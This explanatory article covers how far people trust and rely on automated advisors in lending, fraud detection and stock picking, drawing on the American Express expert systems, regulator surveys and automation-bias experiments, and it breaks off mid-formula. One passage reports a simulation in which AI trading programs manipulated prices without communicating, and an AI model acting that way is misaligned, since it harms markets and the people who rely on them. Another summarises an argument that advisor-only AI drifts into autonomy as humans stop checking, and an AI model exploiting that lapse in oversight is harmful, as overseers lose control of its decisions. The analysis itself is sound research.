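# AI advisors on loans, credit fraud and stocks: why they were expected and how far people trust them

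## What are these systems, and what does it mean to trust one?

An automated decision system is software that scores a case, recommends a decision or makes the decision itself. It may apply rules that people wrote, a statistical formula, or a model that a computer fitted to past cases (machine learning). Lenders use such systems to judge who should get credit, card companies to pick out transactions that look fraudulent, and investors to choose what to buy. Often a person still makes the final decision after seeing the system's output. The result then depends on how good the output is and on how the person uses it, and that use is harder to measure than it looks.

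### Loan scores, fraud alerts and stock recommendations

A loan-scoring system uses information from an application and a credit record, such as income, existing debts, the amount requested and past late payments. It produces a number that ranks applicants by how likely they are to default (fail to repay). The lender picks a cut-off. Some lenders show the loan officer only the number, while others have the software turn it into "approve", "decline" or "refer". The score usually lacks soft information, which is knowledge about a borrower that is hard to put into data, such as family support or the prospects of a business.

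A card-fraud system checks each transaction, often in a fraction of a second. It compares the amount, merchant, place, time and device with the cardholder's usual spending and produces a fraud score. If the score is above a high threshold, the software may block the payment. For a middling score, it may alert a reviewer, who looks through the account, perhaps phones the customer, and then clears the payment or confirms the fraud.

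A stock recommendation system uses prices, company accounts and news, and sometimes the investor's goals and tolerance for loss. It produces a rating (buy, hold or sell), a price forecast, or a suggested portfolio.

The time it takes to learn whether a system's output was right varies a lot. Cardholders tend to dispute fraudulent payments within weeks. A loan can take years to go bad, and if the lender rejects an applicant, no one learns whether that person would have repaid. A stock recommendation can make or lose money by luck, so a single outcome is little evidence of whether it was sensible. This matters because nearly every measure of how well people use advice requires a known right answer.

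### From showing data to acting alone

Lenders can give software different amounts of control over a loan application. In the simplest setup, the software shows the loan officer the applicant's payment history and credit score, and she interprets them herself. In the second, it recommends "decline" and the officer decides. In the third, it sends the refusal at the end of the day unless she stops it. In the fourth, it sends the refusal without anyone reviewing it. Human-factors engineers have used scales with as many as ten steps, but these four are enough here.

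An advisor is a system that recommends a decision but leaves the final choice to a person. A decider is a system whose output takes effect without a person's approval. A system that sends out a loan refusal unless an officer intervenes is therefore a decider, because the officer doesn't have to approve the refusal. An override is a decision by a person that differs from an advisor's recommendation.

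These categories overlap in practice. A bare score printed next to the lender's cut-off works as a recommendation. An officer who must clear 200 files a day may be the final decision-maker in name only.

British financial firms reported few fully autonomous uses of AI in 2024. For the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, a UK financial regulator, surveyed 118 firms. Some automated decision-making featured in 55% of the AI uses the firms reported. Of those, 24% were semi-autonomous, meaning that the software could make a range of decisions but a person oversaw the critical or ambiguous ones. Only 2% of uses were fully autonomous. These percentages count uses, not decisions, so a fraud filter that blocks thousands of payments an hour counts the same as a tool one analyst uses once a week. The regulators repeated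 the survey for the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Jakubowski (2026), in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*, describes its findings as wider adoption with limited use in autonomous trading and execution.

### Trust is a belief, reliance is a behaviour

Trust is a person's belief that a system will perform well. Reliance is what the person does with the advice, and researchers measure it by checking whether the person's decision follows the advice. In *Trust in automation*, a widely used 2004 review, Lee and See argue that beliefs about a system shape an attitude, which shapes an intention, which leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. They reserve the word "trust" for the attitude, but the important distinction for interpreting experiments is between what a person thinks or feels about a system and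 what the person does.

Trust affects how much people rely on a system but doesn't fully determine it. Lee and See describe an operator who trusts the automation and intends to use it but has no time to engage it. In lending, the reverse can happen. A loan officer may distrust a score but follow it anyway, because the queue is long or because she must justify each override to her manager in writing. Accountability, the expectation of having to justify a decision to someone who can impose consequences, can therefore change reliance without changing trust.

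Two recent studies, neither about finance, suggest that a questionnaire about trust is weak evidence of whether a loan officer will follow an AI system's advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared participants' ratings of their own reliance on an AI system with how often they followed its recommendations. The correlation was 0.425, which means the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) reports interviews with students who trusted human experts more than AI but relied on AI more, partly because social barriers kept them from turning to the experts. Such interviews can establish that people sometimes rely more on the source they trust less, but not how often this happens.

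### Over-reliance, under-reliance and a hundred loans

*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) points out that no rate of accepting advice is correct in itself, so researchers usually judge reliance by whether the advice was right. Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice.

Algorithm aversion means rejecting advice from an algorithm that one would accept from a person. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid's output instead of checking for oneself. Psychologists have run many experiments on automation bias, and they distinguish two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong instruction although better information was available. An omission error occurs when a person misses a problem because the aid did not report it, as when a fraud reviewer overlooks a stolen card because no alert came up.

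Suppose a lender's system recommends approval or refusal on 100 applications and is right on 80 of them. An officer follows 76 of the 80 right recommendations and 15 of the 20 wrong ones. The choice is yes or no, so whenever she rejects a wrong recommendation she makes the right decision. She therefore makes 76 + 5 = 81 right decisions. Her over-reliance is 15 out of 20, or 75%, and her under-reliance is 4 out of 80, or 5%. She corrects five of the system's mistakes and adds four of her own, so the lender gets one more right decision than it would from the system alone.

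Two imaginary colleagues with the same 100 files help to put the 75% in proportion:

| Officer | Right advice followed (of 80) | Wrong advice followed (of 20) | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 100% | 0% | 80 |
| The officer above | 76 | 15 | 75% | 5% | 81 |
| A sceptic | 60 | 5 | 25% | 25% | 75 |

The sceptic has by far the lowest over-reliance but gets the fewest decisions right. Ranking these three people by over-reliance alone would reverse, or nearly reverse, their order by correct decisions. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) shows that research also tends to focus on over-reliance. Of the 22 studies it reviewed on how appropriately people rely on AI advice, 13 measured over-reliance and only 8 measured under-reliance.

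The table also shows why telling people to be more careful may not help. An officer who can't tell which recommendations are wrong does best to accept all 100. She can do better than the system only if she can sometimes tell its mistakes from its correct recommendations.

This arithmetic gives every mistake equal weight, but some mistakes cost lenders more than others. A bad loan can lose the whole sum, while refusing a good loan loses only the profit on it. If most of the errors the sceptic caught were wrongful approvals, she might cost the lender less than either of the other two officers.

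Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable the system is in the kind of case at hand. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds what the system can do and "distrust" for trust that falls short of it. Say that 70 of the 100 applicants are salaried and the system is right on 65 of them, while the other 30 are self-employed and it is right on only 15. It is still right on 80 overall. An officer who trusts it "about 80%" on every file trusts it too little for salaried applicants, where it is right 93% of the time, and far too much for self-employed ones, where it is right 50% of the time. Her trust lacks what Lee and See call specificity, which covers differences between a system's functions and also changes over time, as when a score built in good years is used in a recession.

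### First answer, advice, final answer

Most experiments on these questions borrow the judge-advisor design from research on how people take advice from each other. The participant (the judge) studies a case and gives a first answer, then sees the advice and either keeps or changes that answer. Of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 used a sequence of this kind. Four showed the advice together with the case, and some of those four also used the sequence.

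The first answer is needed because a decision that matches the advice doesn't show whether the person relied on it or already thought the same. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) criticizes studies that count only agreement for this reason.

Go back to the officer with 81 right decisions and suppose that she had written down a first answer each time. On the 80 files where the system was right, she was right unaided on 60. On the 20 where it was wrong, she was right unaided on 11 and made the system's mistake on the other 9. Alone, then, she would have scored 71. Her first answer and the advice clashed on 31 files, and those are the ones that tell researchers something. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives names to the four things that can happen:

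| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Name | Files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance | 16 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Incorrect self-reliance | 4 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance | 5 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | 6 |

Two ratios summarise the table. Relative AI reliance is how often she switched to the right answer when she was wrong at first and the system was right, which was 16 times out of 20, or 80%. Relative self-reliance is how often she kept her answer when she was right at first and the system was wrong, which was 5 times out of 11, or 45%. She agreed with the system on 91 files but changed her mind on only 22.

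In that table, "over-reliance" covers only the 6 files on which she gave up a right answer, so the rate is 6 of 11 (55%) rather than the 15 of 20 (75%) under the broader definition. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) likewise measures over-reliance against the answer the person would have reached alone. Both ways of counting are reasonable, but their percentages are not comparable. Unless otherwise noted, over-reliance here has the broader meaning of following wrong advice, whatever the person first thought.

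For numerical answers researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

An investor expects a share to reach $50, sees a forecast of $60 and settles on $54. The investor moved $4 of the $10 toward the forecast, so the weight is 4 ÷ 10, or 0.4. A weight of 0 means the investor ignored the forecast, and 1 means they adopted it fully. If the first estimate equals the forecast, the weight is undefined because the formula divides by zero.

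The yes-or-no version has the same limitation. We can't tell from this design whether the advice did any harm on the 9 files where the officer and the system made the same mistake. She might have caught some of those errors on a second look if the system had not seemed to confirm her view.

A bigger problem is that the design makes people answer before they see the advice. At a bank, the score may be on the screen before the officer has read the file. People tend to stay near an answer they have already given, so laboratory studies may understate how much people rely on advice that comes first. The design is also poor at detecting omission errors, which typically happen when a person never forms a separate view.

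In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people or crowd workers, and 7 studies simulated the AI. Most of the 22 looked at one-off interactions, whereas a loan officer may work with the same score for years and see it fail. Few researchers have run an experiment with real officers and a real score, although nothing in the design prevents it.

The design suits chatbots even less well. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that it needs a clear separation between the person's contribution and the system's, which a conversation does not provide. A loan officer might ask a chatbot to summarise an application, then ask about the applicant's debts, then ask for arguments on both sides. By then the answers have already influenced the officer a good deal, although the chatbot has not made a recommendation and may never make one.

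### What "unvalidated" means

The calculations so far depend on knowing which 80 recommendations are right. Validation is a way to find out. It means testing whether the system performs as claimed in its intended use, on cases that were not used to build it. An unvalidated system is one that nobody has tested in this use, so it may be excellent or worthless.

The words "in this use" matter in that definition because a score that one lender tested on salaried credit-card customers is unvalidated when another lender applies it to small firms, however good the original results were. Validating a system is also different from understanding it. In the 2024 Bank of England survey, 46% of firms reported only a partial understanding of the AI they used, largely because outside suppliers had built some of it. A firm could still test such a system thoroughly, just as it could fully understand a simple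 hand-written rule without ever having checked whether the rule works.

Without validation, nobody knows how reliable a system is, so nobody can calibrate their trust to match. The lender in the example would know only that the officer followed 91 recommendations and overrode 9. Even if the lender assumed, without checking, that the system was right 80 times in 100, the officer could have made anywhere from 71 right decisions, if all nine overrides rejected right recommendations, to 89, if all nine rejected wrong ones.

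## Why were AI systems expected to advise people rather than decide for them?

The expectation that AI would recommend and people would decide goes back to the expert systems of the 1980s. These programs applied rules that developers, who called themselves knowledge engineers, wrote after interviewing a human specialist about how she reached her decisions. In Software Memories' *AI memories*, an analyst who dealt with the vendors at the time explains that an expert system took in facts and a question and returned a recommended decision. The standard example was MYCIN, a research program that recommended antibiotics for infections.

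Kingston (1989), in *Commercial Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that few AI systems could do a task as well as a trained, experienced person, but that many could still be worth buying if they took over the routine part of someone's job or supplied knowledge that nobody in the company had. If the program is worse than the expert, it makes sense to leave the final decision to a person. This reasoning is harder to apply to American Express, the US card company, which had one of the most publicised expert systems of the period. In testing, the program did better than the people it was built to advise.

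### The Authorizer's Assistant and a $5,000 rug

According to *AI at AmEx*, an article in the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's, American Express started its first expert system, for foreign exchange, in 1984, but gave it too broad a task and eventually abandoned it. Its next system, the Authorizer's Assistant, dealt only with whether the company should approve a charge.

Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work*, written when the system was new, gives the example of a usually thrifty cardholder who tries to buy a $5,000 Oriental rug. The shop asks American Express for approval. The company's main authorisation software handles most requests without involving anyone, but it refers a charge for closer attention if, for instance, the cardholder has no record of paying earlier charges, or the size or frequency of the purchases suggests fraud. The rug is out of character, so the software sends the request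 to the Assistant.

The Assistant retrieves the cardholder's past transactions and other account data, and applies rules that encode what experienced authorisers know. If these rules don't settle the case, the charge goes to a human authoriser. The Assistant gives her polite questions to ask the cardholder over the phone, then an assessment of the cardholder's creditworthiness and a recommendation to approve or decline. Another screen lists the conclusions behind the assessment, with a short statement of company policy justifying each one. The authoriser then decides whether to approve the charge.

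So the system decided some charges and advised on others. Descriptions from the 1980s tend to mention only one of these roles. Kingston describes recommendations, while Time told its readers that "the computer will decide". *The Credit Assistant* (Dzierzanowski, Hestenes and Lawson, 1992) describes both. Two of its writers worked for American Express and the third for Inference, the company's software supplier. Perhaps the Assistant began deciding cases only after Kingston wrote, or perhaps Kingston left that out.

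Sources also disagree about when the system went into service. Kingston expected full deployment "during 1988" in an article published in July 1989, so he presumably wrote it earlier. Hernandez (2001), citing a company director, reports in *American Express Authorizer's Assistant* that production began in the last quarter of 1988. Dzierzanowski and colleagues date nationwide production in the United States to November 1989. Both production dates could be right if one office started before the others, as happened with the company's next system, but this is a guess.

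Kingston reports that in validation testing, the Assistant authorised 96.5% of transactions correctly, while human authorisers averaged 85%. It was also much faster on most transactions.

I would not rely on the exact figures, because Kingston doesn't say how many charges the test covered or how the testers knew the right answer. The right answer is hard to establish for refused charges, as it is for refused loans. If the testers used the judgement of senior authorisers as the standard, the program had an advantage, because its rules came from people like them. Kingston's acknowledgements also include an employee of Inference, which had an interest in good results. Still, the gap is large, and American Express kept the system. In 2001 the original rules were still in use, as part of a system that had grown to about 35,000 rules.

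### Did the job need a person?

If the program made fewer mistakes than the staff, the company needed another reason to leave decisions with people, and the obvious candidate is common sense. Kingston writes that the Assistant couldn't use anything a person would gather from the name of the shop or restaurant. It also couldn't make allowances for a customer who said "It's winter, and my wife has had a baby prematurely". An authoriser who heard that would understand why the customer's spending had jumped, but she would also have to judge whether it was true, because a thief with a stolen card could tell the same story.

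An authoriser's common sense improves the result only if it corrects more mistakes than it adds. Suppose 35 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong. An authoriser spots an impressive 25 of them, but also rejects 3% of the correct ones, or 29. With the 10 that were missed, that makes 39 mistakes instead of 35. The gap in common sense between people and AI systems has also narrowed a great deal since 1989. Current language models can infer the kind of shop from its name and understand a remark about a premature baby, although they too can be lied to.

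Legal responsibility is a weaker reason than it sounds, because a company generally has to answer for its decisions, such as wrongly cancelling a card, whether or not an employee approved each one. In *AI and the future of retail financial services*, a review for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Mills (2026) heard from no firm that wanted to change the rules that hold senior managers accountable, though many were considering how to comply with them as automation increases. At American Express, the law was a reason to use software. US states have different rules on debt collection, and Dzierzanowski and colleagues say their system kept analysts from using a method in Maine that was legal only in Minnesota. Some laws do require human review of certain decisions, which the section on accountability covers.

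Staff acceptance is harder to judge as a reason for the advisor role. An authoriser may well prefer a program that helps her to one that replaces her, and Kingston wrote of AI freeing people to concentrate on less routine problems. For the company's next system, Dzierzanowski and colleagues used business analysts as the experts, and they attribute much of the 18-month schedule to settling requirements and getting agreement from every US operations centre, so the developers evidently needed staff on their side. But an advisor depends on acceptance more than a system that decides, because an authoriser can ignore a recommendation but never sees a charge that the software has already settled. The advisor role didn't remove the threat to jobs either. Dr. Dobb's put the Assistant's output at the work of 700 authorisers, with savings in the tens of millions of dollars. None of these accounts includes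 the most relevant figure, how often authorisers followed the recommendations.

A company would want the software so that its policy is applied consistently, but consistency is a poor reason to let people overrule it, since any override may depart from that policy. Software that only advises can still make decisions somewhat more consistent, because an authoriser who sees the relevant policy next to each conclusion is less likely to invent her own.

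One practical advantage of people, though, is that a manager can announce a new policy in the morning and expect staff to apply it that afternoon. American Express changed its loan policy several times while it was developing the Assistant. Kingston says the specialised development tools made it easy to alter the rules, but Dzierzanowski and colleagues list the difficulty of making rapid changes on the company's mainframe as a weakness of their later system.

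The best reason for keeping people involved is that some cases are unusual, and a program's average accuracy is a poor guide to how well it handles them. Suppose the Assistant settles 800 of 1,000 referred charges and gets 10 wrong. It passes the other 200 to an authoriser with advice that is wrong on 25, so it is right on only 87.5% of them. The authoriser from the earlier example, who spots about 71% of mistakes and rejects 3% of good advice, corrects 18 mistakes and adds 5. The total number of mistakes falls from 35 to 22, whereas the results got slightly worse when she reviewed every charge.

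These numbers are invented. They depend on the generous assumption that she is as perceptive on hard cases as on easy ones, and on the software being able to tell which cases are hard. A commenter on *AI memories* who worked with expert systems recalls that they "didn't know what they didn't know" and gave absurd answers to problems slightly outside their rules. If that was true of the Assistant, it would have settled some of the strangest charges alone. Even so, this reason supports having people review a small, well-chosen share of the cases, but not having a person approve everything.

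### More authority on busy days

American Express's next system, the Credit Assistant, shows how easily that division can change. The company introduced it at one centre in August 1991 and across the country that December. It reviewed whole accounts instead of single charges. Statistical models picked out risky accounts, such as those with overdue balances, and queued them for analysts. When an analyst opened an account, the Credit Assistant gathered the data, highlighted anything noteworthy and recommended an action, which could range from looking again in a few weeks to cancelling the card.

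Analysts had previously needed an average of 22 computer transactions to resolve a case. Now a single transaction could review the data, annotate the account and produce the advice. Dr. Dobb's reports that the company estimated the benefit at 20% higher productivity and at least $1.4 million saved a year.

Dzierzanowski and colleagues also describe a control panel for managers. If volumes were unexpectedly high, a manager could use it to authorize the system to resolve certain cases without human intervention. Planned enhancements would let the system decide some cases by itself, write letters to cardholders and order further information. The paper lists "referral reduction", meaning fewer cases sent to analysts, as one of three broad uses for such systems.

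The reasons for keeping a person apply just as much on a busy day, because the accounts are just as unusual and the software has no more common sense. But making customers wait for an analyst does more harm then. The company could test the system and measure its effect on operations, so a manager who gave it more authority may have had evidence for doing so. In the paper's example, though, the manager does this in response to workload, not accuracy.

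### Why an advisor might not stay one

Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, make a general forecast based on this kind of pressure. They discuss artificial general intelligence, or AI that performs at or above the human level across a wide variety of tasks. One proposal for making it safe is to build a system that only answers questions and leaves all action to people. Sotala and Yampolskiy doubt that its owners would keep it that way, and they base much of their argument on ordinary software.

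Firms may let machines make decisions to save money or to act faster. Once a machine does a task about as well as a person, running it may cost less than paying a salary. High-frequency trading programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, too fast for a person to approve each trade, and a trader who insisted on approving them would lose to competitors who didn't. Sotala and Yampolskiy conclude that autonomous systems will increasingly dominate any broad field with high stakes, opponents and a need to act quickly. They name fraud detection as a field that could use as much intelligence as possible. They argue that if the other side is also automating, a firm may have little choice but to hand over more and more control.

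This argument fits card fraud well, since payments can't wait and thieves change their methods when the old ones stop working. It fits lending less well, because most applicants aren't trying to cheat the lender and many can wait a day for an answer. The argument for lending depends mainly on cost, which matters most for small loans, where an hour of an officer's time can use up the profit. In stocks, people saving for retirement don't need to trade in milliseconds.

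Even in fraud detection, only part of the work has to be fast. A bank must block a suspicious payment at once, but it can unblock it later, after an employee phones the customer. The need for speed is therefore a better reason to expect automatic first responses than to expect the end of human review. Autonomy can also do harm. According to the paper itself, rapid automated trading contributed to the "flash crash" of 2010, when US share prices plunged.

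Sotala and Yampolskiy also argue that even when people keep the final say, they may lack the time, motivation or confidence to check the advice they get. They cite a warning about APACHE, an expert system that advised doctors. As the profession came to trust it, doctors might start to act on its recommendations automatically, and the recommendations might become hard to challenge. Following the system is also a good way to avoid blame, much as officials avoid it by following procedure to the letter. The system would then be making the decisions, even though nobody had changed the software. The paper offers no measurements to support this prediction about behaviour, so the prediction has to be judged by the experiments and lending data in later sections.

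### How much AI decides in finance in 2026

Much of the forecast has come true at American Express itself. Koetsier's *How American Express uses AI to automate 8 billion decisions* introduces an interview with one of the company's risk executives by saying that it has used AI to manage every risk decision since 2015. Eight billion decisions a year is about 250 a second, too many for any workforce to approve one by one. The change is smaller than it looks, because ordinary software already handled most charges in the 1980s. The total also doesn't show what share of referred cases a person still decides, which would be more informative.

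For the industry as a whole, the answer depends heavily on the definition. Several recent surveys cover agents, which are AI systems that can carry out a series of actions through other software. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the results of the latest Bank of England and FCA survey, published in October. EconoTimes' *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance* (2026) reports on a poll by the research firm FT Longitude. CIO Dive quotes a June report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit group. The earlier British survey, from 2024, is included for comparison.

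| Source | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England, 2024 | 118 UK firms | Fully autonomous decisions | 2% of AI uses |
| DIGIT | 105 UK firms | Agents with broad autonomy | 2% of firms |
| DIGIT | The same 105 firms | Agents that act within preset rules | 46% of firms |
| EconoTimes | 300 bank executives in 31 countries | Autonomous decisions in credit or risk | 10% of executives |
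| CIO Dive | Financial services firms | Agents with autonomy | 93% of firms that have agents |

The two 2% figures can't show whether anything changed between 2024 and 2026, because one is a share of AI uses and the other a share of firms. The 46% may be more important, because such an agent needs no approval for actions within its rules, so it makes decisions itself. The Cloud Security Alliance found agents at 62% of firms, so its 93% is about 58% of all the firms it covered. Between 2% and 58% of firms have therefore handed decisions to agents, depending on what "autonomous" means.

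In the British survey, 80% of firms used agents to support human decisions, and the most common kinds of agents were for office productivity and coding. At most 9% of firms had, or expected to have within a year, agents that execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers. The regulators present the results as evidence about the 105 firms that took part, not the whole industry.

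Bank executives expect this to change. In the FT Longitude poll, 76% foresaw AI making credit or risk decisions autonomously and at scale within five years. Their forecast could be wrong, and SAS and Microsoft, which sponsored the research, both sell AI to banks. One Chinese lender, however, went from human to automated decisions and then partly back, to a mixture of the two.

Trading is the odd case, because Sotala and Yampolskiy's argument looks strongest there. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), relays a Financial Times report that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI decide trades on its own. Presumably "AI" here excludes the conventional trading programs that have placed orders unaided for years. If so, these firms automated the tasks that need speed long ago but are still reluctant to hand over those that need judgement. The same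 article describes a Wharton business school simulation in which trading programs that never communicated could still manipulate prices by reacting to each other.

Regulators expect AI systems to become more autonomous and are uneasy about it. In its 2026 letter *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, the Bank of England warns that risks are likely to increase, "potentially rapidly", as firms deploy more advanced AI. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the Bank's Financial Policy Committee also said in November that autonomous systems could amplify market swings if many of them respond to similar information. Mills found that retail firms still mostly keep a person involved but are already trying out more autonomous systems. He thinks few parts of financial services will become fully autonomous.

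Consumers can now hand over decisions too. On 2 December 2026 OpenAI opened Dots, its personal agents, to subscribers who pay $20 a month. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) describes agents that complete tasks without waiting for instructions and can make purchases through the accounts a user connects. In a more cautious example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, the agent finds that a television the user bought is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

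Mills's consumer research suggests demand for AI that does more than advise. One in five UK adults is already open to AI making decisions for them, and interest is strongest where choices feel complex or high-stakes, such as debt advice, pensions and investments. About 26% trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice, but few people realise that the formal routes to compensation won't apply if the advice is bad.

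## What happens when people work with an imperfect automated aid?

Sotala and Yampolskiy predicted that people would stop checking the advice they get, so a system meant to advise would in effect make the decisions. Psychologists can test this by giving people an aid that is sometimes wrong and a reliable way to catch its mistakes. In the best-known experiment of this kind, reported in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students flew a simulated aircraft with or without such an aid.

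### Eighty students and a hundred events

Skitka describes the design in *Automation*, her final report to NASA on the research. Each of the 80 students flew eight flights of a little over eight minutes each. Their most demanding job was keeping a moving target centred with a joystick. They also had to watch a map and a set of gauges, and press the right button when the aircraft passed a marked point or a gauge went into the red. There were 100 of these events across the eight flights.

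Half the students had a monitoring aid, a program that announced events and told them what to do. It was right on 88 of the 100 events. It failed to report six, so the students could make an omission error on each. On another six, it gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted, so the students could make a commission error on each.

The experimenters had told these students that the aid could fail in both ways and that the gauges and map were always accurate. At the end, all of them still remembered that the gauges were accurate. So nobody had a good reason to side with the aid when it disagreed with a gauge.

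| Events | Right with the aid | Right without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 6 that the aid failed to report | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong directive | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

These are averages per student. Some come from Skitka's report, and the rest are calculated by subtraction. Any response to an unreported event counts as correct.

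Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unreported events, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong directives. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one student followed none. They still got five more events right overall than students without the aid, because it helped so much on the ordinary events.

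In their abstract, Skitka and colleagues write that participants without the aid "out-performed" those who had it, which is true only of the 12 events on which the aid failed, not of all 100 together. Even among those 12, the NASA report directly compares the two groups only on the six events that the aid failed to report, because students without the aid had no wrong directives to obey. Someone who reads only the abstract could easily conclude that the aid made people worse at the job.

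Whether an aid like this is useful depends on how often it fails. It increased correct responses by about 0.13 per event when it was right and reduced them by about 0.52 per event when it was wrong. At those rates, it would stop being useful if it failed on about 20 events in 100 instead of 12. The students scored almost exactly what the aid would have scored alone. They would have scored about 95 if they had used its help on the 88 ordinary events and stayed as alert as the other group on the remaining 12.

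### They distrusted the aid and obeyed it anyway

After the flights, the students estimated on average that the aid had reported about 81% of events and that about 82% of its directives were right. The true figure was 94% in both cases. Although they underestimated the aid's reliability, they had still obeyed about two thirds of its wrong directives.

Low stated trust therefore doesn't prevent over-reliance, which is another reason for lenders not to judge reliance by questionnaire.

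Trust still made some difference. Students who thought the aid gave more wrong directives tended to make fewer errors, with correlations of −0.35 for omission errors and −0.44 for commission errors. (The text of Skitka's report has this relationship reversed, apparently because the sign in its table was misread.) Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges also tended to make more errors. Someone could feel this way and still have a low opinion of the aid.

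### Did they look, or did they look and disregard it?

Omission errors are fairly easy to explain, since people who expect a prompt check less on their own. Commission errors could happen in several ways. Suppose the system recommends approving a loan, but a payslip in the file shows half the income that the applicant stated. The officer may never open the payslip, may open it but be too distracted to take in the number, or may notice the discrepancy and assume the system is right.

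According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review treats automation bias and the related failure to monitor a machine as problems of how people allocate attention. People are especially likely to skip checking the machine when they already have a lot to think about.

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) had participants supervise the life-support system of a simulated space capsule while an automated aid diagnosed its faults. Participants had to click on a reading to see it for ten seconds, so the computer could record which readings they looked at. In earlier experiments with much the same task, between 21% and 75% of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis. Most of those who accepted it hadn't looked at all the readings they needed to test it, and only a minority of the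 participants who had looked at them all accepted it. Manzey and colleagues also found that some participants looked at the readings but didn't notice that they contradicted the diagnosis, while others noticed the contradiction and discounted it.

Skitka tested what people do when they don't have to check the instruments themselves. She asked 70 students to imagine that a flight computer indicated a fire in one engine while the gauges indicated a fire in the other. She told them how reliable each source was and asked which engine they would shut down. The students mostly followed the more reliable source and showed no overall preference for the computer. This fits the idea that people in the flight simulator had failed to check, although reading a scenario with stated probabilities is very different from working in a busy cockpit.

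In two further scenarios, about a car and a nuclear plant, when either the computer or the gauges recommended action and the other recommended doing nothing, people tended to side with the one that recommended action. The aid in the flight simulator always recommended an action, so some of the commission errors may have had little to do with the advice coming from a computer.

Good evidence shows that some people do discount what they have already seen, and *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) collects several examples. In a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, participants studied a partner's past choices and then decided whether to cooperate. Among those who judged the partner very likely not to cooperate, 6% cooperated when they had no advice, compared with 44% when they received advice to cooperate that was labelled as coming from an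 AI. Advice from a human expert had no significant effect.

Jovchevski and colleagues also cite an experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 67 of 560 cases, the experts replaced their own assessment with the AI's. This improved the answer 29 times and made a correct answer wrong 38 times. The improvements offset most of the harm, so deferring to the AI made the experts' answers only slightly worse overall.

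### Telling people to check did little

If the main problem is that people don't look, telling them to look should help. Skitka tested this with 144 students, 48 of whom flew alone and 96 in pairs. She told some that they could verify the aid's directives and others that they must. A third group also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. For half the students in each group, the word "Verify" appeared on the screen with every directive.

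Students who were told they could verify directives obeyed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong ones, and those who were told they must verify them obeyed 3.31. Students who had learned about the errors obeyed 2.59, or 43%, which was the only significant improvement. Neither the on-screen prompt nor the second crew member made a detectable difference.

Nothing reduced omission errors, probably because advice to check a message is no use when no message appears.

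The result for pairs is a concern for any bank that relies on a second signature. The co-pilots also had arithmetic problems to do, and the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from adding a second person. But two people who see the same recommendation may make the same mistake, especially if each assumes that the other has checked. The same researchers also tested whether holding people accountable helps, which a later section covers.

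Letting people see the aid fail looks more promising. In the life-support experiments, participants who had experienced a failure during training relied less on unverified diagnoses. Manzey and colleagues found that failures affected people's behaviour more than a run of good advice did. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) mentions another method supported by experiments, having people decide before they see the recommendation. A lender could do both by planting known errors among practice files and hiding the score until the officer has written down a decision. Both would take up officers' time, which lenders often buy these systems to save.

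### Better AI, less effort

An aid that rarely fails gives people less reason to check it. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a field experiment with professional recruiters, tests whether this can make a better system produce worse decisions. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, starts with a model of a recruiter who must decide whether a candidate is good. The AI gives a signal *s* between 0 and 1, and the recruiter works out

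P(good | s) = s^(a−1) p ÷ [s^(a−1) p + (1 − s)^(a−1) (1 − p)]

Here *p* is the share of candidates who are good and *a* is the AI's precision. When *a* is 1 the signal carries no information, and as *a* rises the probability moves towards 0 or 1. The recruiter can also study the application properly, which takes effort *C* and always reveals whether the candidate is good. A correct decision is worth 1, so she does so only when the probability lies between *C* and 1 − *C*.

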